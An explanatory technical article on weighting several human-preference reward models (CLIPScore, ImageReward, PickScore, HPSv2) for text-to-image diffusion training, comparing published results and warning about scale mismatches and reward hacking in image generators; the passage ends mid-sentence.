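# Combining several human-preference scorers in a weighted sum for text-to-image models, and the risks of fixed weights

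## What are the scorers, and where does their combined score enter?

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. People cannot rate every picture a model makes, so developers who want it to make pictures people like rely on scorers, also known as reward models. A scorer is a separate network that takes a prompt and an image and returns one number, which estimates how a person would judge the image's quality or its fit to the prompt. CLIPScore, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 recur in research on open models. All four have known faults, so developers often multiply each score by a hand-chosen weight, add the results and optimise the total. The weights usually stay the same for every prompt, user and stage of training. This is simple but risky, because a model optimised for the total can raise it in ways the developers did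 not want.

### From noise to an image

Most current image generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. Both begin with random noise and remove it step by step. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, describe the flow-matching version, which now dominates. During training, a real image $x_0$ and a block of pure noise $x_1$ go into a blend,

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1,$$

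where $t$ runs from 0 (all image) to 1 (all noise). The network receives the blend, the value of $t$ and the prompt, and learns to predict the direction $x_1 - x_0$ that leads from image to noise. Generation runs the other way. The sampler starts from fresh noise, asks the network for the direction, takes a small step back toward the image, and repeats. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model, takes 40 such steps by default. Different starting noise leads to a different picture, so a single prompt has many possible images, and some are much better than others.

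This training teaches the network to imitate images and captions from the web, not to make pictures that people like. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists the resulting problems: miscounted objects, duplicated or distorted limbs, unappealing styles and harmful content. Aligning a model with human preferences means making it more likely to produce the pictures people would choose. The usual method, which comes from language models, is to train a base model, fit a reward model to human choices, then optimise the base model against the reward model (*The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025).

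### From choices to a score

Developers of scorers mostly ask people to compare images, not to grade them. An annotator reads a prompt, looks at two images and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects such choices to numerical scores. If a scorer gives two images for prompt $c$ the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

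$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}.$$

If two images have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers either one is 50%. For each recorded choice, the training loss is $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the score of the image the person chose and $r_l$ is the score of the image they rejected. The loss is large when the rejected image has the higher score, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss.

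A diagram by Xu and colleagues shows four images with scores of 0.6, 0.3, −1.4 and −2.0 for a prompt that asks for a painting of an ocean with clouds and birds. The best image scores 0.3 higher than the second, and $\sigma(0.3)$ is about 0.57, so the formula predicts that people choosing between the two would pick the best image 57% of the time. It scores 2.0 higher than the third image and 2.6 higher than the fourth, which raises the prediction to 88% and 93%.

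The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding five points to every image's score for a given prompt would change no prediction, so people's choices don't determine where zero lies, and it can differ between prompts. This is why *HPS v2* (tgxs002, 2023), the scorer's official code repository, tells users to compare scores only between images made from the same prompt. The unit does have a meaning, since a one-point lead on the scale used in training always corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, but published scores are often on a different scale.

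### The four scorers

CLIPScore is the oldest of the four and the only one with no human preferences in its training. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, designed it to judge captions written for existing images. Its backbone (the pretrained network that supplies its features) is CLIP, in the fairly small version ViT-B/32. CLIP turns a text into one vector and an image into another. Its training, on 400 million image–caption pairs from the web, pulled the vectors of true pairs together and pushed those of mismatched pairs apart. For a caption vector $\mathbf{c}$ and an image vector $\mathbf{v}$, the score is

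$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(\mathbf{c}, \mathbf{v}), 0).$$

A high value means that the image and text match in the way a web picture matches its caption. It doesn't measure whether anyone would like the picture. Hessel and colleagues observed cosines between roughly 0 and 0.4 and chose the factor 2.5 to stretch that range to about 0 to 1. Later papers often omit the factor or use a different one, so the "CLIP score" of an ordinary generated image is about 0.27 in the tables of Xu and colleagues and about 26 in those of *Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which studies inpainting, the task of filling in a missing region of a picture.

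ImageReward is built on BLIP, a different pretrained network for images and text. CLIP processes images and text separately, but in ImageReward their features interact before a small final network turns them into a score with no fixed bounds. Xu and colleagues recruited annotators through a data company and trained them with written guidelines. The annotators rated each image for alignment with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked between four and nine images per prompt. A ranking of $k$ images without ties yields $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, and 8,878 prompts produced 136,892 pairs. Average scores for six well-known generators ranged from −1.24 to 0.26, while scores for single images in the paper's diagrams range from −2.0 to 1.2.

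PickScore was trained on choices made by the people who wrote the prompts. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes a web application in which a user typed a prompt, saw two images, and chose one or declared a tie. A new image then replaced the rejected one, and the user chose again. The training data held 583,747 such examples from 4,375 users. The team fine-tuned a large CLIP model, ViT-H/14, in less than an hour on eight graphics processors. PickScore multiplies the text vector by the image vector and by a constant called the temperature. It converts the scores of two images into probabilities with a formula identical to Bradley–Terry. In training, a tie counts as half a choice for each image. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, average PickScores lie between 20.6 and 22.4. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports values between 0.20 and 0.23, apparently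 the same quantity without the temperature factor of about 100. These ranges are narrow, but a one-point difference on the larger scale corresponds to a predicted 73% preference for the higher-scoring image.

HPSv2 has the same backbone as PickScore, but its preferences came from annotators rather than from the users who wrote the prompts. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) introduced the dataset behind it, for which the annotators ranked images made from the same prompt. tgxs002 counts about 798,000 pairwise choices from these rankings, covering some 430,000 images, most of them from nine generators and the rest photographs. The score is again a cosine, usually multiplied by 100. In 2024 the developers released HPSv2.1, retrained on higher-quality data, and tgxs002 warns that its scores are not comparable with those of the original. In the benchmark tables, average scores across the same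 22 generators run from 23.6 to 27.9 under the original version and from 14.5 to 31.3 under HPSv2.1, a spread almost four times as wide.

Three of the four scorers are based on CLIP, so they are less varied than they appear from their names. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) points out that PickScore and HPSv2 were built from the same CLIP ViT-H/14 network. CLIPScore uses a smaller CLIP model, and ImageReward is based on a different kind of model.

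Newer scorers have changed both the backbone and the data. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) objected in *HPSv3* that earlier scorers had learned mainly from the output of Stable Diffusion and its variants, and that CLIP and BLIP extract too little from an image. They replaced the backbone with Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images). They also added pictures from newer generators and almost 58,000 high-quality photographs, and had 9 to 19 annotators judge each pair in the main part of the data. HPSv3 predicts a mean and a spread for each image's score, and averages the Bradley–Terry probability over both images' possible scores, so that contested pairs in the data do less damage. *HPSv3++* extends this work with pictures from still newer generators and from models already altered by reinforcement learning.

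| Scorer | Backbone | Human choices in its training | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP ViT-B/32 | None | 0 to 1 (raw cosine 0 to 0.4) |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 136,892 pairs, trained annotators | −2 to 1.2 |
| PickScore | CLIP ViT-H/14 | 583,747 examples, app users | 20 to 23, or 0.20 to 0.23 |
| HPSv2 | CLIP ViT-H/14 | 798,000 choices, annotators | 23 to 28 (generator averages) |
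| HPSv2.1 | CLIP ViT-H/14 | Retrained on higher-quality data | 14 to 31 (generator averages) |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | 1.17 million pairs, annotators and Midjourney users | 0 to 11 (generator averages) |

### The mixture

The combined score, called the mixture from here on, is a weighted sum. For an image $x$ and a prompt $c$,

$$R(x, c) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, R_k(x, c),$$

where $R_k$ is the output of the $k$-th scorer and $w_k$ its weight. Eyring and colleagues write their objective in exactly this form, with HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and CLIP as the four terms.

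The weights determine how much of a gain on one scorer offsets a loss on another. If one scorer has twice the weight of another, a loss of one point on the first cancels a gain of two points on the second, and the combined score stays the same. Each scorer's arbitrary zero is harmless here, since adding a constant to the score of every image for a prompt changes neither their order nor the differences between them. The arbitrary unit does matter, because at a weight of 1 each, a score that runs from −2 to 1.2 can change the sum far more than a score that runs from 0.20 to 0.23.

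### Five uses of the mixture

The mildest use leaves the base model unchanged. A developer generates $n$ images for a prompt, computes $R$ for each and keeps the highest-scoring one. Kirstain and colleagues tested this with PickScore alone, on 100 images per prompt made from five starting noises and twenty variants of the wording. Human judges preferred the selected image to an ordinary single output in 71.4% of comparisons, and to the image that CLIP ranked highest in 71.3%. In a similar test by Xu and colleagues, with 9 to 64 images per prompt, ImageReward's selections beat random ones 77.1% of the time. Best-of-$n$ selection multiplies the computation needed for each picture by $n$. It can return only images the base model already produces, which limits the effect of a faulty scorer.

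A developer can also search for good starting noise directly, which is what Eyring and colleagues do. Their method, ReNO, treats the noise $\varepsilon$ as the thing to optimise and improves it by gradient ascent:

$$\varepsilon \leftarrow \varepsilon + \eta\, \nabla_{\varepsilon}\Big[K(\varepsilon) + \sum_k w_k R_k\big(G(\varepsilon, c), c\big)\Big].$$

Here $G$ is the image generator, $\eta$ the step size, and $K$ a term that keeps the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise. The gradient passes from the scores back through the image and the generator to the noise, while the generator's weights stay frozen. This is slow and numerically unstable with a generator that needs dozens of steps, and earlier methods took 10 to 40 minutes per image. ReNO uses generators distilled to a single step and takes 20 to 50 seconds for up to 50 updates. Eyring and colleagues deliberately limit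 the number of updates, because the noise that maximises the sum would probably yield an image that scores highly because of the scorers' errors.

Passing the gradient further back, into the generator's weights, makes the change permanent. Xu and colleagues introduced this approach as ReFL. It starts from noise and denoises without tracking gradients until it reaches a randomly chosen step among the last ten of forty. It then takes one step with gradients on, jumps straight to a prediction of the finished image, scores that prediction, and passes the gradient back into the model. ReFL uses late steps because predictions made before step 15 all score badly, and the scores clearly separate good images from bad ones only after about step 30. It also keeps the ordinary training loss to slow overfitting. On prompts from real users, human judges preferred the tuned model to the original Stable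 Diffusion 1.4 in 58.8% of comparisons. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) extends the gradient through the full sampling procedure and offers truncated versions that need less computation. All these methods need differentiable scorers. The four described above qualify, and combining them only requires summing them in the loss, as *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) observes.

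Reinforcement learning drops the need for a gradient from the scorer, so the mixture can include hard rules, such as a program that counts the objects in a picture. The version that matters most here is group-relative training, or GRPO, which came from language models. Research on its use for images has grown explosively since mid-2025, according to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026). *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the generic loop. The model generates a group of $G$ images for one prompt, the mixture scores each of them, and every image receives an advantage,

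$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

With ImageReward as the only scorer, the four ocean paintings above have a mean score of −0.625 and a standard deviation of 1.10, so the formula gives them advantages of about 1.11, 0.84, −0.70 and −1.25. Training then makes the first two images more likely and the last two less likely. Subtracting the mean also removes the effect of the scale's arbitrary zero, because the whole group shares a prompt.

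The update treats each denoising step as a decision and gives every step of an image the same advantage, because the score arrives only at the end. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a step under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated the image. Training maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big),$$

which removes any incentive to move a probability more than a small fraction $\epsilon$ in one update. Flow-matching models posed a difficulty, since after the initial noise they are deterministic and their steps have no probabilities to adjust. Liu and colleagues and Xue and colleagues both solved it by adding a controlled amount of fresh noise at every step. Liu and colleagues also keep a penalty, the KL term, on drift away from the base model. Xue and colleagues leave it out because it made little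 difference in their experiments.

The scorers can be combined at two points in this procedure. The developer may add the raw scores and compute one advantage from the sum, as the formula above implies. Xue and colleagues instead compute an advantage for each scorer and add those, because scorers often use different scales. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) addresses the same problem outside group-relative training. It replaces the group average with a critic, a network that predicts the final score from a half-finished image, and gives each scorer its own output on the critic. Training progressed slowly when the scorers shared one output.

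The last use turns scores back into choices. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected images without running a scorer during training. The pairs originally came from people. To avoid that expense, Yuan and colleagues generate several candidates per prompt, score them, and label the highest-scoring one preferred and the lowest-scoring one rejected. The loss for a pair is

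$$-\log \sigma\Big(-\beta\big[(L^w_\theta - L^w_{\text{ref}}) - (L^l_\theta - L^l_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big),$$

where $L$ is the denoising error on an image, $w$ and $l$ mark the preferred and the rejected image, $\theta$ is the model in training, "ref" is a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss reacts. The loss falls when the model gets better at denoising the preferred image, relative to the frozen copy, and worse at denoising the rejected one. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes the effect as an adjustment of the denoising process at each step. The sigmoid is the Bradley–Terry formula again. As *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains, DPO amounts to fitting that formula with a score implied by the model's own probabilities. Here the mixture decides only which image gets which label.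 A pair that differs by a hair and a pair that differs enormously enter the loss in the same way.

### Reward hacking

All of these methods look for images with high scores, but a high-scoring image is not always a good one. In reward hacking, the score rises while the images get worse by the standard the score was meant to measure. For example, models that Xue and colleagues trained on HPSv2.1 alone tended to produce unnatural pictures with an "oily" look. HPSv2.1 scores these pictures highly, although it is meant to predict what people prefer.

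The optimised score cannot show this, because it rises whether or not the pictures improve. Detecting it takes a person, or a scorer that was not used in the optimisation. Liu and colleagues tracked four such automatic measures, including ImageReward, while they trained a model on PickScore. But any judge who looks at one picture at a time will miss a loss of variety. When Liu and colleagues removed the KL penalty, image quality held up but the variety of the pictures collapsed, which they count as reward hacking too.

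## Why not optimise a single scorer?

A single scorer is simpler because it needs no weights, but Eyring and colleagues give two reasons for combining several. First, the scorers were trained on different prompts and different people's choices, so together they cover more of what makes a picture good. Second, the scorers have different faults, so when one overrates an image, the others may not.

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that optimising for one scorer can lower others. Ba and colleagues optimised a model for CLIP alone and tracked three other scorers. After 400 steps, CLIP had risen by 7.3% and ICT, another measure of how well the image matches the text, by 6.2%. The two measures of human preference had fallen, HPS by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%, though both had changed by less than 0.1% in the first 200 steps. They explain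 that a mediocre model can improve on every score at once, and that conflicts appear near the Pareto frontier, where no score can rise without another falling.

*GDRO* (2026) gives a clear example of why it helps to check one scorer against another. It examines models trained with Flow-GRPO (Liu et al.) to put legible text into images, where the only reward came from a program that reads the text. The models learned to enlarge the lettering and turn it to face the viewer. These images got full marks from the program, but the text dominated them and most of the other detail disappeared. UnifiedReward, a scorer not used in the training, tends to give such images lower scores. *GDRO* cautions that these scores follow the trend but don't measure the damage precisely.

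A lower score from a second scorer can offset a gain in the first only if the second has enough weight. In the experiment by Ba and colleagues, the CLIP score rose by about 0.021 from 0.29, while the HPS score fell by about 0.007 from 0.26. An unweighted sum of the two would still have risen by about 0.014. To cancel the gain, HPS would have needed almost three times the weight of CLIP.

### The ReNO ablation

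The fullest test of whether scorers complement each other dates from 2024 and uses models that are now old. Eyring and colleagues ran ReNO, their search for better starting noise, with all 15 combinations of four scorers, from each alone to all four together. The generator was SD-Turbo, a one-step version of Stable Diffusion 2.1. Each run updated the noise 50 times and kept the image with the highest combined score.

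The results were evaluated with two outside measures, T2I-CompBench and the LAION aesthetic predictor. T2I-CompBench is a benchmark of compositional prompts that tests attribute binding, meaning whether colours, shapes and textures appear on the right objects. For "a yellow reindeer and a blue elephant", the reindeer must be yellow and the elephant blue. A question-answering network scores each image between 0 and 1. The LAION aesthetic predictor rates how attractive an image is without using the prompt. The table shows eleven of the sixteen rows.

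| Scorers optimised | Colour | Shape | Texture | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SD-Turbo) | 0.551 | 0.445 | 0.569 | 5.647 |
| CLIPScore | 0.663 | 0.550 | 0.662 | 5.475 |
| HPSv2 | 0.644 | 0.545 | 0.686 | 5.752 |
| PickScore | 0.634 | 0.507 | 0.624 | 5.711 |
| ImageReward | 0.772 | 0.610 | 0.733 | 5.611 |
| PickScore + HPSv2 | 0.659 | 0.557 | 0.677 | 5.776 |
| PickScore + ImageReward | 0.780 | 0.630 | 0.735 | 5.662 |
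| HPSv2 + ImageReward | 0.771 | 0.623 | 0.752 | 5.692 |
| CLIPScore + HPSv2 + ImageReward | 0.774 | 0.624 | 0.752 | 5.677 |
| PickScore + HPSv2 + ImageReward | 0.778 | 0.630 | 0.746 | 5.713 |
| All four | 0.783 | 0.624 | 0.747 | 5.704 |

Results from optimising one scorer at a time support the idea that scorers measure different things. CLIPScore and ImageReward improve attribute binding but lower the aesthetic score. PickScore and HPSv2 raise the aesthetic score but improve binding less than the other two do. Optimising all four together raises both binding and the aesthetic score above the baseline, which is why Eyring and colleagues chose the full set.

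The case for using all four scorers is much weaker. ImageReward alone achieves 92% to 95% of the full set's gain in binding. Every combination that includes it scores at least 0.771 on colour, and none without it scores above 0.689. The full set comes first only on colour, where it beats PickScore plus ImageReward by 0.003. PickScore with HPSv2 has the best aesthetic score, and HPSv2 alone also beats the full set on aesthetics. Adding CLIPScore to the other three scorers raises colour by 0.005 and texture by 0.001, but lowers shape by 0.005 and the aesthetic score slightly. These differences are tiny, and the table gives no margins of error.

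The table does support adding one well-chosen second scorer. Optimising ImageReward alone gives an aesthetic score of 5.611, slightly below the baseline. Adding HPSv2 raises the score to 5.692, improves shape and texture a little, and leaves colour practically unchanged.

ImageReward's lead may also be partly due to the test. The network that answers the binding questions is a version of BLIP, and Xu and colleagues built ImageReward on BLIP too, so the two may make the same mistakes. ReNO's weights also favour ImageReward, so it is less surprising that the mixtures containing it behave alike. The aesthetic predictor, meanwhile, is a weak measure of image quality. When Eyring and colleagues optimised it directly, the score went up but the pictures did not always look better. They suspect that it is easier to game because it ignores the prompt.

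A smaller comparison in the same paper, on the first 50 prompts in each binding category, is stronger evidence against relying on CLIPScore alone. Optimising only CLIPScore raised that score from 0.362 to 0.483, while optimising all four scorers raised it to 0.437. Yet the images from the four-scorer runs were more faithful to their prompts, with colour binding at 82.1% against 70.1% and shape binding at 77.4% against 66.9%. ImageReward could again be responsible for most of the difference, since this comparison has no run with ImageReward alone.

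### The user study

Eyring and colleagues also ran a human study using just over 1,000 prompts from Parti-Prompts, a public collection that includes long and artistic requests. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants saw two images for a prompt and said which they would prefer to receive, which looked better and which was more faithful to the text, with the option of declaring a tie. Each comparison of two models involved at least 339 people.

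SD-Turbo with ReNO won 77% of comparisons against plain SD-Turbo and more than 60% against each of three other models, including SDXL, a larger model that takes 50 steps per image. HyperSDXL was the strongest one-step model in the study, and with ReNO it won 54% of comparisons against the 8-billion-parameter version of Stable Diffusion 3. The preference for ReNO was stronger for looks than for faithfulness to the prompt.

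These are good results for ReNO, but they don't show that mixing helps. Every comparison is between ReNO with all four scorers and either a different model or the same model without ReNO. None compares the mixture with ImageReward alone, and the ablation suggests that the result would have been close. Eyring and colleagues warn that studies on Mechanical Turk can be noisy. They also left out several groups of prompts, including those for abstract subjects and indoor scenes, to reduce the number of comparisons.

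### ReNO's other guards

ReNO is also a poor test of cross-checking, because the mixture is only one of its protections against reward hacking. Others include freezing the generator, stopping the search early, and capping the size of the gradient at every update to prevent sudden large changes to the picture.

For noise $\varepsilon$ made up of $d$ numbers, the term $K$ that keeps it close to ordinary random noise is

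$$K(\varepsilon) = (d-1)\log\lVert\varepsilon\rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert\varepsilon\rVert$ is the length of the noise vector. Setting the derivative with respect to length to zero gives $(d-1)/\lVert\varepsilon\rVert = \lVert\varepsilon\rVert$, so $K$ is largest at a length of $\sqrt{d-1}$. For 10,000 numbers that is about 100, and ordinary random noise nearly always has almost exactly this length. The search therefore loses points if it stretches or shrinks the noise. $K$ takes no account of the pattern within the noise, so the other limits still matter.

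These guards may keep an image from collapsing even without a mixture of scorers. Eyring and colleagues replaced the scorers with a crude rule that rewarded the red channel and penalised the other two, so a solid block of red would have scored best. The image never collapsed into a single colour, although the car in the picture changed colour and then the background began to change. They credit the frozen, well-trained generator and the restriction on the noise.

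### Mixtures in reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning removes the most important of these safeguards because it changes the generator itself, often over hundreds or thousands of updates. Checking scorers against one another therefore matters more during fine-tuning, and mixtures of scorers have become standard in the reinforcement-learning recipes of 2025 and 2026.

Xue and colleagues added CLIP to HPSv2.1 to get rid of the oily look, and found that it kept the pictures more natural. They also tested on GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether the right objects appear in the right number, colour and position. FLUX, a strong open model, scored 0.659 before training, 0.561 after training on HPSv2.1 alone, and 0.687 after training on both scorers. Its HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.304 to 0.343 with both scorers, compared with 0.372 with HPSv2.1 alone.

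In the same experiment on the much older Stable Diffusion 1.4, however, the second scorer made no real difference to GenEval, which rose from 0.421 to 0.521 with HPSv2.1 alone and to 0.522 with both. This fits the account by Ba and colleagues. The weak model could improve on everything at once, while FLUX was probably close enough to its limits that a gain on one measure meant a loss on another.

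Li, Cui and colleagues (2025) say they combine scorers in *MixGRPO*, a faster variant of group-relative training, because the scorers "capture complementary aspects of quality." They trained FLUX on HPSv2.1 alone and on HPSv2.1 plus CLIP, using both their own method and that of Xue and colleagues, and judged the results with three scorers they had not used in these training runs.

| Training method | Scorers optimised | PickScore | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
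|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FLUX) | None | 0.227 | 1.088 | 3.370 |
| Xue and colleagues | HPSv2.1 | 0.227 | 1.141 | 3.270 |
| Xue and colleagues | HPSv2.1 + CLIP | 0.228 | 1.314 | 3.377 |
| Li and colleagues | HPSv2.1 | 0.228 | 1.396 | 3.370 |
| Li and colleagues | HPSv2.1 + CLIP | 0.229 | 1.416 | 3.430 |

The second scorer helped on all three measures with both methods. This is better evidence for mixing than the ReNO user study, because only the set of scorers changes within each pair of runs. The gains are uneven, with PickScore barely improving and ImageReward improving far more under the older method than under the newer one. All three measures are scorers rather than human ratings, and ImageReward and UnifiedReward both partly measure how well an image matches the prompt, which CLIP was added to improve. Li and colleagues also concede that reward hacking remains likely late in training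 when the scorers cannot fully assess image quality.

*DiffusionNFT* (2025) combines several rewards to improve a model broadly. It trains Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv2.1, and in later stages adds the GenEval checker or a text-reading program. Training on a single reward can improve a model much more narrowly. A model trained only on GenEval reached 0.98 on that benchmark, but it rendered text correctly less often than the base model with its usual sampling settings (0.36 against 0.59) and had a lower HPSv2.1 score (0.251 against 0.279). The model trained on all five rewards scored 0.94 on GenEval, 0.91 on text rendering and 0.331 on HPSv2.1.

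A run trained only on PickScore did much better than the GenEval run on scorers not used in training. It scored lower than the five-reward model on ImageReward (1.29 against 1.49) but higher on aesthetics (6.17 against 6.01). None of these comparisons isolates the effect of combining rewards, because the five-reward model also trained in several stages and used 40 sampling steps per training image instead of 10.

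Chen, Ban and colleagues (2026) write in *ReCAST* that a single reward is "rarely sufficient" and that optimising any one reward too hard easily leads to reward hacking. An equal-weight sum of PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv2.1 has become a common choice. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses it after normalising the scorers' scales, and *DualHeads* (2026), which trains few-step generators, adopts the same sum from *DiffusionNFT*.

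## How are the weights chosen?

A weight both converts a scorer's units into those of the mixture and sets how important that scorer is. Developers usually pick a single number by hand to do both, and they often publish only a sentence or two explaining their choice.

### Matching ranges by hand

In all their experiments with ReNO, Eyring and colleagues gave ImageReward and CLIPScore a weight of 1.0 each, while HPSv2 got 5.0 and PickScore only 0.05. The weights differ so much mainly because the scorers use different scales.

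The weights are easier to compare once every scorer is on a scale from 0 to 1. If a scorer's usual range runs from $a$ to $b$, the position of a score $R$ within that range is $s = (R-a)/(b-a)$. Solving for $R$ and multiplying by the weight $w$ gives

$$wR = wa + w(b-a)\,s.$$

The term $wa$ is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect which image scores higher. The weight on the new scale is therefore $w(b-a)$, the original weight times the width of the range.

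| Scorer | Weight | Usual range | Width | Weight on a 0-to-1 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 1.0 | −2 to 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 62% |
| HPSv2 | 5.0 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 15% |
| CLIPScore | 1.0 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 15% |
| PickScore | 0.05 | 20 to 30 | 10 | 0.5 | 8% |

Eyring and colleagues write that these weights make the four terms roughly similar in size, with more emphasis on ImageReward. ImageReward has four times the converted weight of HPSv2 or CLIPScore and eight times that of PickScore, but they don't explain why they weight it so heavily. Their ablation doesn't settle this either, because it only switches scorers on and off, which tests ImageReward at weights of 0 and 1.0 but not at values such as 0.5 or 2.0.

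The ranges in the table are also rough, and probably too wide for both PickScore and CLIPScore. When Eyring and colleagues left one scorer out of the optimisation and measured it before and after, PickScore averaged between 22.0 and 23.8 across three generators, and CLIPScore between 0.33 and 0.39, though scores for single images vary more than averages. If CLIPScore runs from 0 to 0.4, as Hessel and colleagues observed for the raw cosine, its converted weight drops from 1.0 to 0.4.

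ReNO's formula contains a fifth weight, 0.01, on the term $K$ that keeps the noise close to ordinary random noise. Doubling all four scorer weights would not change their importance relative to one another, but it would halve the importance of $K$ relative to them. In group-relative training without a separate penalty, doubling the scorer weights has no effect, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it.

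### The same name in different units

Copying published weights is risky because implementations of the same scorer can use different units. In lucaeyring's *update-params*, a revision of the code behind ReNO's public demo, the default weights for HPS, ImageReward and PickScore match the paper, but the default for CLIP is 0.01 where the paper has 1.0. The code probably multiplies the CLIP cosine by 100, as is common, so that both versions give the same result. If so, using the paper's value in the code would make CLIP a hundred times too influential, with a converted weight of 100 against 4 for ImageReward.

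PickScore has the same problem, since some papers report it as about 22 and others as about 0.22. ReNO's weight of 0.05 is for the larger scale, and the equivalent for the smaller scale is 5.0. If 0.05 were used on the smaller scale, moving from the bottom to the top of PickScore's range would add only 0.005 to the weighted sum, so the scorer would have almost no effect. Liang and colleagues report average PickScores of 0.20 to 0.25 for their trained models but −1.09 and −1.43 for the two base models. A cosine can't be lower than −1, so the base models' values must be errors or come from a different scale.

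A weight's effect also depends on the scorer's version. The "HPSv2" in ReNO is HPSv2.1, whose scores are much more spread out, so a weight of 5.0 gives it far more influence than it would give the original HPSv2. ReNO's "CLIPScore" also differs from the scorer that Hessel and colleagues introduced. ReNO computes it with a ViT-H/14 network, so three of its four scorers share the same architecture.

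### Weights as exchange rates

The weights determine how large a gain on one scorer must be to offset a loss on another. Under ReNO's weights, a rise of 0.1 in HPSv2 adds 0.5 to the weighted sum, which offsets a fall of 0.5 in ImageReward. The rise is half of HPSv2's usual range, while the fall is an eighth of ImageReward's. To offset the same fall, PickScore would have to rise by 10 points, its entire usual range, or CLIPScore by 0.5, more than the whole range of cosines that Hessel and colleagues observed, so in practice neither could do it alone.

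We can also judge these rates by the scorers' own predictions. A one-point lead in ImageReward predicts about the same degree of preference as a one-point lead on PickScore's larger scale, but ReNO treats one ImageReward point as worth 20 PickScore points. ImageReward therefore has 20 times PickScore's weight when measured by predicted preference, compared with eight times when measured by range. A developer could defend either measure of how balanced the weights are.

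Fixed weights apply the same trade-off between scores to every prompt, whether it asks for exactly four lamps or a dreamy landscape. Whoever sets the weights is therefore making a claim about how much prompt fit people would give up for a more attractive picture, even if they only meant to put the scores on a similar scale.

### Equal weights

Many developers give all the scores equal weight. Yue, Ye and colleagues (2026) do this in *Know Your Step*, where they train models to generate images in a few steps. They sum PickScore and CLIP for general preferences, and also include HPSv2.1 and GenEval for prompts about the number and arrangement of objects.

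Even with equal weights, how much each scorer affects the sum depends on the units of its scores. Yue and colleagues describe their training sum as equally weighted but don't state the units of the scores in it. In their results table, GenEval is a percentage and HPSv2.1 is a fraction. Training raised FLUX's GenEval score by 19 points, from 67.5 to 86.5, and its HPSv2.1 score by 0.025. If the scores entered the sum in those units, the GenEval gain counted about 760 times as much as the HPSv2.1 gain, compared with about eight times as much if GenEval entered as a fraction.

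Yue and colleagues tested the choice of scorers by training on CLIP alone, PickScore alone and the two together, with FLUX as the base model. They then evaluated the results with two scorers not used in training.

| Scorers optimised | PickScore | CLIP | HPSv2.1 (held out) | UnifiedReward (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 22.01 | 27.92 | 0.312 | 3.421 |
| PickScore | 22.58 | 26.74 | 0.298 | 3.398 |
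| Both, equal weights | 22.46 | 27.68 | 0.353 | 3.511 |

The equal mixture beats both single scorers on the held-out measures and loses little on either training score. This is good evidence for using both scorers but weaker evidence for equal weights, because the test covers only the two extremes and the midpoint. A ratio of two to one might do as well or better.

Liang and colleagues weight CLIP, HPSv2.1 and GenEval equally and draw equal numbers of prompts from three matching datasets. They say the even split gives each update a balanced mix of objectives. The share of prompts from each dataset works like a second set of weights, since a model trained on more GenEval prompts gets more updates aimed at counting and placing objects.

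They also add the three scores to compare training methods, and the choice of units affects the conclusion. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, their method beats GRPO by about 0.12 on the sum. Its GenEval score is 0.154 higher, but its HPSv2.1 score is 0.026 lower and its CLIP score 0.003 lower. In raw units, the GenEval gain is almost six times the HPSv2.1 loss. However, average HPSv2.1 scores for the 22 generators in that scorer's benchmark tables span only 0.168. The HPSv2.1 loss is about 16% of that span and the GenEval gain is about 15% of its 0-to-1 scale, so by this measure the two changes roughly cancel out.

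Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, avoid mismatched units by rescaling each scorer before they average. For every prompt, a language model or a simple rule writes contrasting prompts with a similar form but a different meaning, such as "a photo of three dogs" for "a photo of two dogs". The scorer rates the same image against all of them. For an image $x$, the original prompt $c_0$ and contrasting prompts $c_1, \dots, c_m$, the new score is

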